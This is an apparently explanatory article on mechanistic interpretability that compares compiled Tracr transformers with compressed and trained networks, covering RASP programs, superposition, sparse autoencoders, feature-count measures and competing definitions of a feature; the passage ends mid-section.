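# Defining and Measuring Features so that Compiled, Compressed and Trained Neural Networks Can Be Compared

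## Compiled models, trained models and the problem of comparing them

A neural network is a series of arithmetic steps that turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The numbers that define each step, called weights, usually come from training, in which an algorithm gradually adjusts them until the outputs on a large set of examples are good. Because people don't choose a trained network's weights by hand, nobody knows in advance what the numbers computed between input and output represent. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to find out by using the weights and these intermediate numbers to reconstruct the procedure the network carries out.

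It is hard to check a claim that some pattern of numbers inside a language model stands for "this text is in French", because there is no record of what the pattern actually means. Compiled models have such a record. They are small networks whose weights a compiler produces from a program that a person wrote and can read, so the meaning of every stored quantity is known in advance. Researchers would like to use this knowledge to understand other networks, by finding the program's variables again in a compressed version of the same network or in a network that learned from data. They call the units they compare features, but disagree about what the word covers. To make the comparison, they need a definition of these units, a measure of how well they have found one, and a rule for deciding when two are the same.

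### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Compiled models and modern language models are both transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, at each token's position. An activation is the vector that a model holds at one place in its computation for one input.

Attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers alternate in changing these vectors. An attention layer moves information between positions. It has one or more heads, each of which computes how much weight every position should give the others, then adds a weighted average of information from them. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix. In small models the function is usually the ReLU, which replaces negative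 numbers with zero. The numbers between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons.

Both kinds of layer add their results to the vector instead of overwriting it, and the running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and everything one layer passes to a later one goes through it. Layers read and write linearly, so an early layer can write along some directions and a later layer can read only those. The information stays there until a layer removes it. The stream's axes have no special status, since rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. A single coordinate, such as the seventh number in a trained model's residual stream, therefore need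 not mean anything on its own.

The residual stream has few dimensions relative to the number of neurons that use it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and all their outputs have to pass through the stream.

### From a program to weights

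Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed RASP (the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language) around these constraints. A RASP variable, or s-op (for "sequence operation"), has one value at each position of the input. A program starts with two built-in s-ops, `tokens` and `indices`. On the input "hello", `tokens` gives h, e, l, l, o and `indices` gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Elementwise operations treat each position separately, as an MLP layer does, so `3*indices` gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12.

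Two instructions, `select` and `aggregate`, combine information from different positions and together correspond to an attention head. `select` compares two s-ops at every pair of positions and returns a table of true and false values, called a selector. `aggregate` takes that table and another s-op, and averages the s-op's values over the selected positions. If a row of the table selects the first two of the values 10, 20 and 30, the result at that position is 15. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

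The running example is a three-line program called `frac_prevs`:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line puts a 1 wherever the token is "x" and a 0 elsewhere. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the 1s and 0s over the selected positions, giving the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The name `frac_prevs` suggests that only previous tokens count, but the current token does too, because the comparison is "less than or equal". Weiss and colleagues used `frac_prevs` in a program that checks balanced brackets, to compare the shares of opening and closing brackets. They left it to others to translate RASP into actual weights.

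Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built that translator. Their compiler, Tracr, works in six steps.

1. It traces the program into a graph, with `tokens` and `indices` as the sources and the output at the far end. In the example, `is_x` depends on `tokens`, `prevs` on `indices`, and `frac_prevs` on both.
2. It works out which values each variable can take. The vocabulary and the input length are finite, so the list is finite. With two letters and three positions, `is_x` can be 0 or 1, and `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
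3. It translates each operation on its own, elementwise operations into MLP blocks and select-aggregate pairs into attention blocks.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers so that each comes after whatever it depends on. Tracr uses rules of thumb here, and the resulting arrangement is correct but sometimes larger than it has to be.
5. It lays out the residual stream. Every s-op gets a subspace of its own, at right angles to all the others and reserved for it from the first layer to the last.
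6. It turns the layout into the weight matrices of a standard transformer, minus layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most trained transformers include.

The labels come from the fifth step. Tracr stores a variable in one of two ways. A categorical variable gets one dimension for each value it can take, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the rest (a "one-hot" code). A numerical variable gets a single dimension that holds its value.

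### The fourteen dimensions of frac_prevs

For an alphabet of four letters and up to five positions, the compiled `frac_prevs` model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input and two hold what the program computes.

| Dimensions | Count | What they hold |
|---|---|---|
| `tokens:a`, `tokens:b`, `tokens:c`, `tokens:x` | 4 | which letter stands at this position |
| `tokens:bos` | 1 | whether this is the marker that opens every input |
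| `tokens:pad` | 1 | whether this is a filler token |
| `indices:0`, `indices:1`, `indices:2`, `indices:3`, `indices:4` | 5 | the position, counted from the first token after the marker |
| `one` | 1 | always 1, for use as a constant |
| `is_x` | 1 | 1 if the token is "x", otherwise 0 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | the fraction of tokens so far that are "x" |

Lindner and colleagues follow the input x, a, c, x through the model. At the position of the "a", the residual stream starts with a 1 in `tokens:a`, `indices:1` and `one`, and zeros elsewhere. The first attention layer adds nothing and is there only because the architecture has to begin with an attention layer. The first MLP layer writes a 1 into `is_x` at both positions that hold an "x". The second attention layer averages the `is_x` values and writes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2 into `frac_prevs` at the four positions. The last MLP layer adds nothing,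 and the output step reads the `frac_prevs` dimension.

A transformer's attention exponentiates each position's score and divides by the total (the softmax function), so no position gets a weight of exactly zero. Tracr approximates true-or-false selection by scoring selected positions 1 and unselected positions 0, then multiplying all scores by 100. An unselected position then gets about e⁻¹⁰⁰ of a selected one's weight. The opening marker scores 1/2 before the multiplication, which makes its weight negligible next to any selected position's but much larger than any unselected one's. It therefore receives nearly all the attention when a selector picks no positions. This fallback relies on the dimensions `one` and `tokens:bos`.

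The variable `prevs` has no dimension in the residual stream because it is a selector, which exists only as a pattern of attention between positions. A search of the residual stream can therefore recover at most two of the program's three lines. After the first MLP layer has run, `tokens:x` and `is_x` hold the same value at every position. They are different variables in the program, and Tracr stores them in different places, but a method based only on which inputs activate a unit cannot distinguish them.

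### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Trained models have no compiler to reserve a subspace for each variable. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied small networks that have to store more features than they have dimensions. It showed that training can fit the features in by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

The smallest interesting case is three features in a plane. If they are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is three arrows of length 1 pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart. To read a feature back, one takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's arrow. The dot products between the arrows themselves form the interference matrix:

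```
         f1     f2     f3
f1        1   −1/2   −1/2
f2     −1/2      1   −1/2
f3     −1/2   −1/2      1
```

In a compiled model, the same table for its 14 dimensions has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. In the triangle, if only the first feature is active, with value 1, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so recovery is perfect. If the first two features are both active with value 1, each reads 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, half its true value. If all three are active with value 1, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero.

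So the scheme works as long as features rarely occur together, a property researchers call sparsity. If each of the three features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 0.7% of inputs, or roughly one in twenty of the inputs where any feature is active. If those errors are acceptable, the model can represent three features in two dimensions.

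A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo this. It is a second, small network that researchers train on the activations of the first. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used, an activation x passes through an encoder and then a decoder, and training minimises a loss L:

```
f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)            encoder
x̂ = W_d f + b_d                          decoder
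L = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁          loss
```

The matrices W_e and W_d and the constant offsets b_e and b_d are learned. The vector f usually has many more entries than x. Each entry of f, together with its column of W_d, is a latent. The entry is the latent's activation on this input, and the column, which has length 1, is its decoder direction. The columns make up the dictionary. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by λ, which the experimenter chooses. This second term pushes most activations to zero on any given input.

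The triangle shows why the penalty helps. When features occur one at a time, the activations lie along three rays from the origin. A latent that points along a ray can rebuild any point on it with an activation equal to the point's distance from the origin, while any mixture of other directions incurs a larger penalty. The dictionary with the smallest penalty is therefore the one whose directions are the three arrows.

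Real activations are less tidy, and the method leaves many choices to the experimenter. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from one layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. The loss doesn't determine the right number of latents. It also doesn't measure how the model later uses the activations, so a low loss doesn't show that a latent matches a variable the model uses.

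### Three comparisons

A compiled model can be small in scope but not compressed. The one above handles a single task on four letters and five positions, yet it uses more dimensions per variable than a trained model does. Three of its 14 dimensions record whether the token is "a", "b" or "c", which makes no difference to the answer. Tracr reserves a dimension for `frac_prevs` from the start, though no layer writes to it until the third. Each position also takes a dimension, so raising the limit from five positions to a thousand would add 995 dimensions without making the task any harder to describe. Lindner and colleagues found that six dimensions were enough for the original task.

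A trained language model has hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions but, if the superposition hypothesis is right, represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suggest thinking of such a network as a noisy imitation of a much larger and sparser one. The compiled model resembles that larger network, but is built for one tiny task. How compressed a model is therefore depends on how many variables share its dimensions, so a six-dimensional `frac_prevs` model can be compressed in the same sense as a language model thousands of times as wide.

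The easiest comparison is between a compiled model and its own compressed version. Lindner and colleagues train one matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, and leave all the other weights as the compiler set them. Every variable in the compiled model has a label. The compressed model is nearly as well documented, because the matrix gives the direction that each labelled dimension maps to. But this doesn't guarantee that the smaller model still uses those directions as the program did, and in one of their two case studies it did not.

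It is harder to compare a compiled model with one that learned the same task from examples, because the researcher knows the algorithm of only the compiled model. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on tasks for which they had RASP programs, and compared the attention patterns. For counting how often each token occurs, the learned pattern closely matched the program's. For reversing a string, the second layer matched, but the first appeared to compute the string's length in a different way. For sorting, a model with one layer fewer than the program called for was almost as accurate as one with the full number (99.0% against 99.8%), apparently because it counted how often each token appears and used the counts to produce the sorted order. Even a sound search of that model for a variable holding each token's target position could find nothing, because the model may not compute one.

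Models that perform the same task accurately can use different algorithms and have nearly unrelated internal representations. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of the programs sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. From each program they made 100 model variants, all at least 96% accurate. They then scored pairs of models from 0 to 1 on how hard it is to tell their internal representations apart. The score averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups.

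The best evidence that trained models sometimes contain short programs comes from Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They reverse the compiler's process by rewriting a small trained transformer as a huge RASP-like program, then pruning it as far as they can while it still agrees with the model on at least 90% of inputs. Success depended heavily on whether the model generalised to inputs longer than those it was trained on. The method recovered programs from models that did so on eight algorithmic tasks, and failed on the three tasks where no model did. Among formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules), it succeeded on 9 of the 14 where models generalised to longer inputs and on none of the 3 where they didn't.

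One of their results is close to the running example. They translated a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string into a program of 16,201,616 lines, then pruned it to three. The pruned program first computes the relative frequency of every token, while `frac_prevs` computes it only for "x". A researcher who looked for a `frac_prevs` variable in that model would therefore have a good chance of finding something.

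Even then, the two models' weights would look different. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) plots the weights of a Tracr model and an ordinarily trained model that both compute `frac_prevs`. Most of the weights are exactly zero in the Tracr model but not in the trained one. The paper's benchmark contains 86 transformers that fall between these two kinds, trained so that chosen parts carry out chosen steps of a known procedure while the weights look natural. The ground truth for these models is coarser than Tracr's because it assigns each step to a whole attention head or MLP layer, without specifying which direction inside the layer carries the result.

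In practice, the most important comparison is between a compiled model and a large model that does the same task among thousands of others. The large model has no list of variables, and it may have no mechanism specific to the task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to amount to a simple RASP program, but they consider it plausible that one contains short sub-programs for particular tasks.

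There is some evidence that findings about small models may apply to large ones. Sun and Toneva applied their score to two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Despite large differences in size, models from the same family scored 0.73 on average in one family and 0.92 in the other, while models from different families averaged 0.13. A high score suggests that two models do the task in the same way, but it doesn't identify any variables in either model.

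Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, addressed the missing list by inserting the variables themselves. They trained GPT-2-large further so that a linear map from its residual stream would reproduce the residual stream of a Tracr model. One of their three programs counts the "x"s in a string of letters. Accuracy on that task rose from zero to 99.2%, and the researchers could read the program's variables out of the large model by name. On strings made up only of "x"s, accuracy fell to 21.9%, compared with 33.3% for a model given ordinary further training. On strings three times as long, it fell to 2.8%, compared with 3.5% for the ordinarily trained model. The compiled program handles strings of only "x"s correctly. The values that the linear map read out of GPT-2-large therefore matched the program's variable on familiar inputs but probably stopped matching it on others.

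## What happens to known features when a compiled model is compressed

Lindner and colleagues compressed two Tracr models and used the compression matrix to see what happened to the labelled dimensions. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) compressed models of two other tasks and counted the features that a sparse autoencoder found. Lindner and colleagues report superposition while Bereska and colleagues report none, partly because they measured different things.

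### One matrix for every layer

Let D be the number of dimensions in the compiled residual stream (14 for `frac_prevs`) and d the smaller number in the compressed one. The compression is a matrix W with d rows and D columns. The model multiplies each layer's output by W when writing it to the stream, and multiplies the stored vector by Wᵀ (W with its rows and columns swapped) when a layer reads it.

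```
write:   h = W x                D numbers become d
read:    x̂ = Wᵀ h = Wᵀ W x      d numbers become D again
```

Lindner and colleagues give the shape of W as D by d, but W must have d rows and D columns for WᵀW to be the 14-by-14 table they plot.

Every layer uses the same W. The other weights stay frozen, so the layers of the compressed `frac_prevs` model still take in and output 14 numbers, and only the stream between them is narrower. Gupta and colleagues object that this leaves the model's structure unchanged, so any component whose weights are all zero stays that way. For example, the two layers of `frac_prevs` that add nothing still add nothing after compression.

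Training adjusts W to minimise the sum of two errors, averaged over inputs:

```
L        = average of (L_out + L_layer)
L_out    = error of the final output, compared with the compiled model's
L_layer  = Σ_i ‖y_i − ŷ_i‖²
```

Here y_i is the output of layer i in the compiled model, and ŷ_i is the output of the same layer in the compressed model. L_out is a squared error when the output is a number, as in `frac_prevs`, and a cross-entropy (a standard penalty on predicted probabilities) when it is a category, such as a token. L_layer is meant to make the compressed model compute the answer by the same steps as the program. Lindner and colleagues weighted the two errors equally and found that other weightings made little difference.

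Using a different matrix for each layer instead of the shared W, or training the other weights too, might have made the compressed model more realistic but would have constrained it less closely to the program. DeepMind released the compiler without the code that trains W, so anyone repeating the experiment has to write that code themselves.

### Reading the interference matrix

WᵀW is the interference matrix of the compressed model, with one row and one column for each of the 14 labelled dimensions. Each column of W is the direction that one variable gets in the smaller space. If M stands for WᵀW, a layer that reads variable i receives

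```
x̂_i = M_ii x_i + Σ_{j≠i} M_ij x_j
```

The diagonal entry M_ii is the squared length of variable i's direction. If it is 1, the variable is recovered at full strength, and if it is 0, the compressed model has dropped the variable. The other entries in the row give the leakage from other variables. If M_ij is 0.2 and variable j has the value 1, variable j adds 0.2 to the reading of variable i.

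In eight dimensions, at most eight directions can all be at right angles, so the other six variables have to disappear or overlap with other variables. Elhage and colleagues measure how much a variable overlaps with the rest by scaling its direction to length 1, taking the dot product with every other direction, and adding up the squares. The result is 0 for a variable with a dimension to itself. A result of 1 or more means some combination of other variables can produce as strong a reading as the variable itself. Each arrow in the triangle of three features scores 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

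How much a leak matters depends on the layer that uses the leaked value. Tracr's attention layers multiply their scores by 100 before the softmax, which makes them sensitive to small errors. Suppose two positions should both score 1, but leakage lowers one to 0.98. After the multiplication the scores differ by 2, and the higher-scoring position gets about seven times the weight of the other. `frac_prevs` relies on an even average over positions, so compression can't distort the index dimensions freely, even though their exact values never appear in the output.

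### What the frac_prevs model keeps

The error of the compressed `frac_prevs` model rises only below six dimensions. Lindner and colleagues plotted the interference matrix for an eight-dimensional version, so the details that follow describe that model, not the smallest one that works.

The three quantities that matter most for the answer, `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, mostly have separate dimensions. `tokens:a`, `tokens:b` and `tokens:c` are gone, as one would hope, since they make no difference to the answer. Lindner and colleagues also ran principal component analysis (PCA) with eight components for comparison, and it did not separate the necessary variables from the unnecessary ones in this way. PCA keeps the directions in which data vary most, whether or not the program uses them, and if all four letters are equally common, `tokens:a` varies exactly as much as `tokens:x`.

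The five index dimensions overlap. Only one is active at any position, so they never interfere by being active together. Elhage and colleagues found the same tendency in their toy models, where the features that overlapped were those that rarely occurred together.

`is_x` and `tokens:x` also share part of their space, which is harder to explain in this way because they are active together once the first MLP layer has run. Lindner and colleagues suggest that they overlap because they carry similar information. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) gives a general account of why such overlap would help. It does not study compiled models, but its argument applies to any two variables that tend to rise and fall together.

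Suppose two variables always have the same value, and the compression gives both of them the same direction, with squared length 1/2. Their part of the interference matrix is then

```
         v1     v2
v1      1/2    1/2
v2      1/2    1/2
```

The readout for each variable is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 when both variables are 1, and 0 when both are 0. Two variables therefore fit into one dimension without error, and no ReLU is needed. In the triangle, leakage from one feature pushed the reading of another away from its true value, but here it supplies the missing half. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference, and use the term linear superposition for overlapping features that a purely linear readout can recover to within a chosen error.

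`is_x` and `tokens:x` can't merge completely, because `is_x` is empty until the first MLP layer computes it from `tokens:x`. If they shared a single direction, as in the table, that layer would read `tokens:x` as 1/2 instead of 1. A partial overlap is a plausible compromise between saving space and reading `tokens:x` accurately.

In a small experiment, Prieto and colleagues showed that the arrangement of features depends on the number of dimensions available. They trained autoencoders on 12 features arranged in a cycle, like the months of the year, with correlations that followed the cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, an autoencoder with a ReLU placed the features in a circle, so that related ones reinforced each other. With six to ten dimensions, it put features in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the negative readings. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own dimension.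 They also found that weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small, favours the reinforcing arrangement. Lindner and colleagues also trained W with weight decay, which may have encouraged the overlap they saw.

### A sorted list with a different code inside

The second program that Lindner and colleagues compressed, `sort_unique`, sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each number, it counts how many others are smaller, which gives the number's place in the sorted list, and then moves the number there. The variable `target_pos` holds these counts, which are 1, 3, 2 and 0 for the input 3, 5, 4, 2.

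The compiled model has 25 dimensions and computes `target_pos` in two steps. An attention layer produces the single number 1/(1 + w), where w is the count, so the four positions in the example get 1/2, 1/4, 1/3 and 1. An MLP layer then converts this number to a one-hot code over six dimensions, `target_pos:0` to `target_pos:5`. The next attention layer compares that code with the one-hot code for the position.

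The compressed model sorts with nearly perfect accuracy. Lindner and colleagues checked whether it still sorts the way the program does by comparing the layer outputs of the compressed and compiled models using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average similarity stayed at about 0.8, even though L_layer had penalised every difference between these outputs during training.

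They traced the mismatch to `target_pos`. The compressed model appears to use one dimension for it instead of six, which suggests that it stores the position as a number rather than a one-hot code. All the weights except W are frozen, so the layers themselves did not change, but W changed their inputs and therefore their outputs. The compiled model already holds the position as a single number one step earlier, so this encoding is not new to the program.

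Cosine similarity can be low after such a change even when no information is lost. If one model marks position 3 with a 1 in `target_pos:3` and the other writes a 3 into a different dimension, the cosine between the two vectors is 0, although either vector gives the position exactly. Whether the two codes count as one feature depends on the definition of a feature. Showing that the later layer uses the new code as the program would requires intervening on the code's value. Lindner and colleagues inferred the numerical code from inspecting the layer outputs, so it is a likely explanation but not an established one.

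This result is the more troubling of the two for using compressed models as answer keys. A user who trusted the labels would look for six directions, one for each position, in a model that may have only one. The user could not have known this from the model's high accuracy, or from the fact that training could change only one matrix. Lindner and colleagues call the result a setback for building compression into the compiler, since the compiler's labels are no longer an exact ground truth, but also a chance to study how networks tend to represent a known quantity.

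### Counting features without labels

A model trained from data has no W to look up. Bereska and colleagues wanted a measure of superposition that works for such models too, so they based it on the latents of a sparse autoencoder. They run the autoencoder on many activations and work out each latent's share of the total activation:

```
p_i = Σ_s |z_i,s| / Σ_j Σ_s |z_j,s|
H(p) = − Σ_i p_i ln p_i
F = exp(H(p))
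```

Here z_i,s is the activation of latent i on sample s, H(p) is the Shannon entropy of the shares, which measures how evenly they are spread, and F is the effective feature count. Ecologists use the same formula to calculate the effective number of species in a habitat when some are common and others rare.

If three latents have shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the entropy is 0.5 ln 2 + 0.5 ln 4 ≈ 1.04, and F is about 2.83. Three equal shares would give exactly 3. If one latent had a share of 1, F would be 1. F cannot exceed the number of latents in the dictionary.

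The measure of superposition is the ratio F/N, where N is the number of dimensions in the layer. The three unequal latents give a ratio of about 1.41 in a two-dimensional layer and 0.94 in a three-dimensional one. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, so that a ratio above 1 means superposition. This can't be true in every case, because three features need three dimensions to be at right angles, however unequal their shares, and F for these three is only 2.83. It is safer to treat F as an index of how many features have large shares.

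To test whether the index tracks superposition, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models of the kind Elhage and colleagues introduced. Each model represented 20 features with five neurons, and the features ranged from almost never zero to almost always zero. The researchers computed reference values for the index directly from the known weights. Then they trained sparse autoencoders with 40 latents on the activations, as one would for a model with unknown features, and computed the index from the autoencoders. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.94. An older measure based on the size of the weights worked on the toy models but failed on the autoencoders, where it gave values of 0.1 to 0.7 instead of the expected 1 to 4.

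A correlation of 0.94 shows that the measure ranks models well, at least for models this simple. But a count of 12 may not mean 12 features, because a measure that doubled every count would have the same correlation.

### Reversal and sorting

Bereska and colleagues then used Tracr to compile two programs, one that reverses a sequence and one that sorts it, with a vocabulary of five symbols and a maximum sequence length of five. They compressed both compiled models in steps. They also trained transformers of the same architecture from scratch on the same tasks. They measured F on the activations after the last layer, using autoencoders with 100 latents.

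The compiled and trained models both settled at 12 effective features (F) for reversal and 10 for sorting. The compiled reversal model has 45 dimensions, so its ratio of effective features to dimensions started at about 0.3. As the stream shrank, F stayed about the same and the ratio rose towards 1. Once the ratio reached 1, further compression reduced F in step with the number of dimensions, and then accuracy collapsed. The ratio never passed 1 for either task.

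The formula does not impose the limit seen in the Tracr models, since the method gives higher ratios on Pythia-70M, a small language model whose layers are 512 dimensions wide. For one MLP layer, Bereska and colleagues report an effective count of 5,600 in one place and about 10,000 in another, both more than ten times the width.

Bereska and colleagues think these tasks probably lack the sparsity that superposition needs, though they didn't test this by varying the sparsity of the Tracr tasks. A categorical variable with five values has one active dimension at every position, so each of its dimensions is active about a fifth of the time on average, compared with 5% in the earlier example of the triangle. Several such variables are active at once, so their errors in superposition would add up. Gupta and colleagues had also left superposition out of their study of semi-synthetic transformers,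 because they expected a model that performs a single task to have too few features to show it.

### Overlap in one paper, no superposition in the other

The two sets of experiments differ in more ways than their conclusions suggest.

| | Lindner and colleagues | Bereska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | `frac_prevs`, `sort_unique` | reversal, sorting |
| What a layer reads | WᵀWx | ReLU(WᵀWx) |
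| Weights on output error and layer error | equal | 0.01 and 1 |
| Sign of superposition | directions overlap in WᵀW | F/N is above 1 |
| Finding | overlap in `frac_prevs` | F/N rises to 1 and stops |

The added ReLU can't easily explain why Bereska and colleagues found less superposition. They added it to remove small negative leaks, as in the toy models, which should reduce the error caused by overlapping directions. The weights on the two errors may have had the opposite effect, because a model penalized mostly for departing from the compiled layer outputs can tolerate less leakage. This is hard to judge because the two papers use different formulas for the output error, and Lindner and colleagues saw little effect from changing the weights in their own set-up.

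The choice of measure accounts for part of the difference. The two variables that always have the same value and share one direction overlap in WᵀW, so they are in superposition by the standard of Lindner and colleagues. But a sparse autoencoder trained on that one dimension needs only one latent, so F/N = 1, which means no superposition. Even in the uncompressed model, where the two variables are at right angles, an autoencoder tends to merge them. If its decoder directions have length 1, two separate latents add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty on activations, while a single latent pointing halfway between the two variables' directions adds √2, or about 1.41. The overlap of `is_x` and `tokens:x` could therefore be exactly as Lindner and colleagues describe it and still add nothing to F/N.

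The overlap of the index dimensions is different, because F is supposed to detect when five directions that are active at different times fit into fewer than five dimensions. It would do so in the triangle, where three equally active latents in two dimensions give a ratio of 1.5. So a `frac_prevs` model with six dimensions might well score above 1, but neither paper reports the measurement. Until someone makes it, the difference between the programs remains a possible reason for the rest of the disagreement, since `frac_prevs` can discard most of its information about the tokens, while reversal has to put every token in its right place.

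### Why equal counts can hide different features

F depends on how the experimenter sets up the autoencoder. Bereska and colleagues showed this with networks of 64 hidden neurons trained on three small logic tasks, each of which was to determine whether the number of 1s among four bits is odd. They varied the number of latents from half to 16 times the number of neurons. When the penalty on activations was 0.1 or more, F levelled off as latents were added. At 0.01, F kept growing because the autoencoder kept splitting single features into finer ones. At 10, the penalty suppressed features altogether.

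The Tracr experiments used a penalty of 0.1. This is within the range where the count had levelled off, but the evidence for that range comes from a different task and a different kind of network. Bereska and colleagues advise comparing counts only between networks measured with identical settings. They make a cautious exception for the Tracr results because accuracy declined just where the number of dimensions fell below F, which suggests that the counts of 12 and 10 may be meaningful as absolute numbers.

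If the compiled and trained models have similar values of F, they need about the same amount of room for each task. That would be a finding about how wasteful the compiler's layout is, but it wouldn't mean that the two models have the same features. F depends only on the shares of activation, not on the directions of the latents or the inputs that activate them. One model could have three latents for three letters and another could have three latents for three positions, and if the shares were 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 in both, F would be 2.83 in both. Models with different numbers of latents can also have nearly the same F. For example, four latents with shares of 0.64, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.12 give 2.85.

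In sorting, for example, the effective count could be misleading. With five symbols and five positions, a count of 10 could mean one feature for each symbol and one for each position, but any other ten equally active latents would give the same count. A model that sorts by counting tokens, as the trained sorter of Weiss and colleagues apparently did, could have the same effective count as a compiled sorter without containing `target_pos`.

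Models can also have different feature counts while computing the same quantity. If `target_pos` takes five values equally often, a one-hot code gives five equally active latents and contributes F = 5 when measured alone. A numerical code can use a single latent, which gives F = 1. The change of code in `sort_unique` could therefore lower the count sharply even if the model still computes the same quantity.

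For a compressed Tracr model, a more direct check is to compare the directions of a sparse autoencoder's latents with the columns of W. Lindner and colleagues proposed trying to undo the compression with dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. Bereska and colleagues trained the autoencoders needed for this comparison, but they used them to count latents and did not report how closely the directions matched.

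## Competing definitions of a feature

Counting a model's features requires deciding what one feature is, and the Tracr models contain two cases where the answer isn't obvious. In the compiled `frac_prevs` model, `is_x` and `tokens:x` hold the same value at every position after the first MLP layer, so they could count as one feature or two. In `sort_unique`, the compiled model uses six dimensions to store each number's place in the sorted list, while the compressed model seems to use one. This could be a single feature encoded in two ways, or six features in the compiled model and a different feature in the compressed one.

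*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), a survey of how networks combine features, reports that the literature has no consensus on what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions in their study of toy models and preferred one, but thought it important not to commit to any of them too early.

### Vehicles and contents

Definitions of "feature" compete partly because the word sometimes means something inside a model, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes something about the input, such as a curve in an image or a positive tone in a text. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends distinguishing the two with the philosophical terms "vehicle" and "content". A vehicle is an internal component or state whose function is to carry information, and its content is what that information is about.

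In the compiled model, the `is_x` dimension is a vehicle whose content is that the token at this position is "x". The `tokens:x` dimension is a different vehicle that seems to have the same content. The one-hot code and the single number are also different vehicles that both represent the number's place in the sorted list.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), which studies how networks lose old abilities when they learn new ones, uses a notation that avoids the confusion. A feature is a pattern in the input that a particular layer encodes. The feature vector gives the direction and strength with which the layer encodes it, and the feature activation measures how strongly the pattern is present in one input. For the input x, a, c, x, the feature could be "this token is x", the feature vector the `is_x` axis, and the feature activations 1, 0, 0 and 1. The notation numbers each layer's features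 separately, so a pattern that two layers encode is listed once for each.

Distinguishing a vehicle from its content leaves open what gives the vehicle that content. Williams and colleagues mention several candidates, including the inputs that activate the vehicle, the behavior it leads to, and its relations to other vehicles. These candidates can conflict. After the first MLP layer, `is_x` and `tokens:x` respond to exactly the same inputs, but only `is_x` affects anything later. They have the same content if activating inputs determine content, but `tokens:x` no longer has any if resulting behavior does.

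The table applies the main definitions to both cases. It counts `is_x` and `tokens:x` just after the first MLP layer and assumes six possible places in the sorted list.

| A feature is | Vehicle or content | `is_x` with `tokens:x` | Place as one-hot code | Place as single number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a property of the input that people recognise | content | 1 | 1 or 6 | 1 or 6 |
| a property to which large enough networks reliably give a neuron | content, selected by vehicles in other networks | at most 1 | unknown | unknown, but the same |
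| a direction that the model writes | vehicle | 2 from the weights, 1 from the activations | 6 | 1 |
| a latent of a trained SAE | vehicle | 1 | 6 | 1 or 2 |
| a variable of the algorithm | the vehicle's role | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| a structure that predicts a concept and affects behavior | both | 1 | 1 or 6 | 1 or 6 |
| a part of the activations that does not split further | vehicle | 1 | 6 | 1 |

### Properties of the input

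Elhage and colleagues took the word "feature" from cases where a neuron or a direction responds to something people can name, such as a car or the gender of a word. One could therefore define features as the human-understandable concepts present in the input. This definition doesn't depend on the encoding, which helps when comparing two models that use different codes. But it doesn't settle how finely to divide the input. For example, "the place where this number belongs" could be one feature or could be split into six ("belongs first", "belongs second" and so on), and people can understand all of them.

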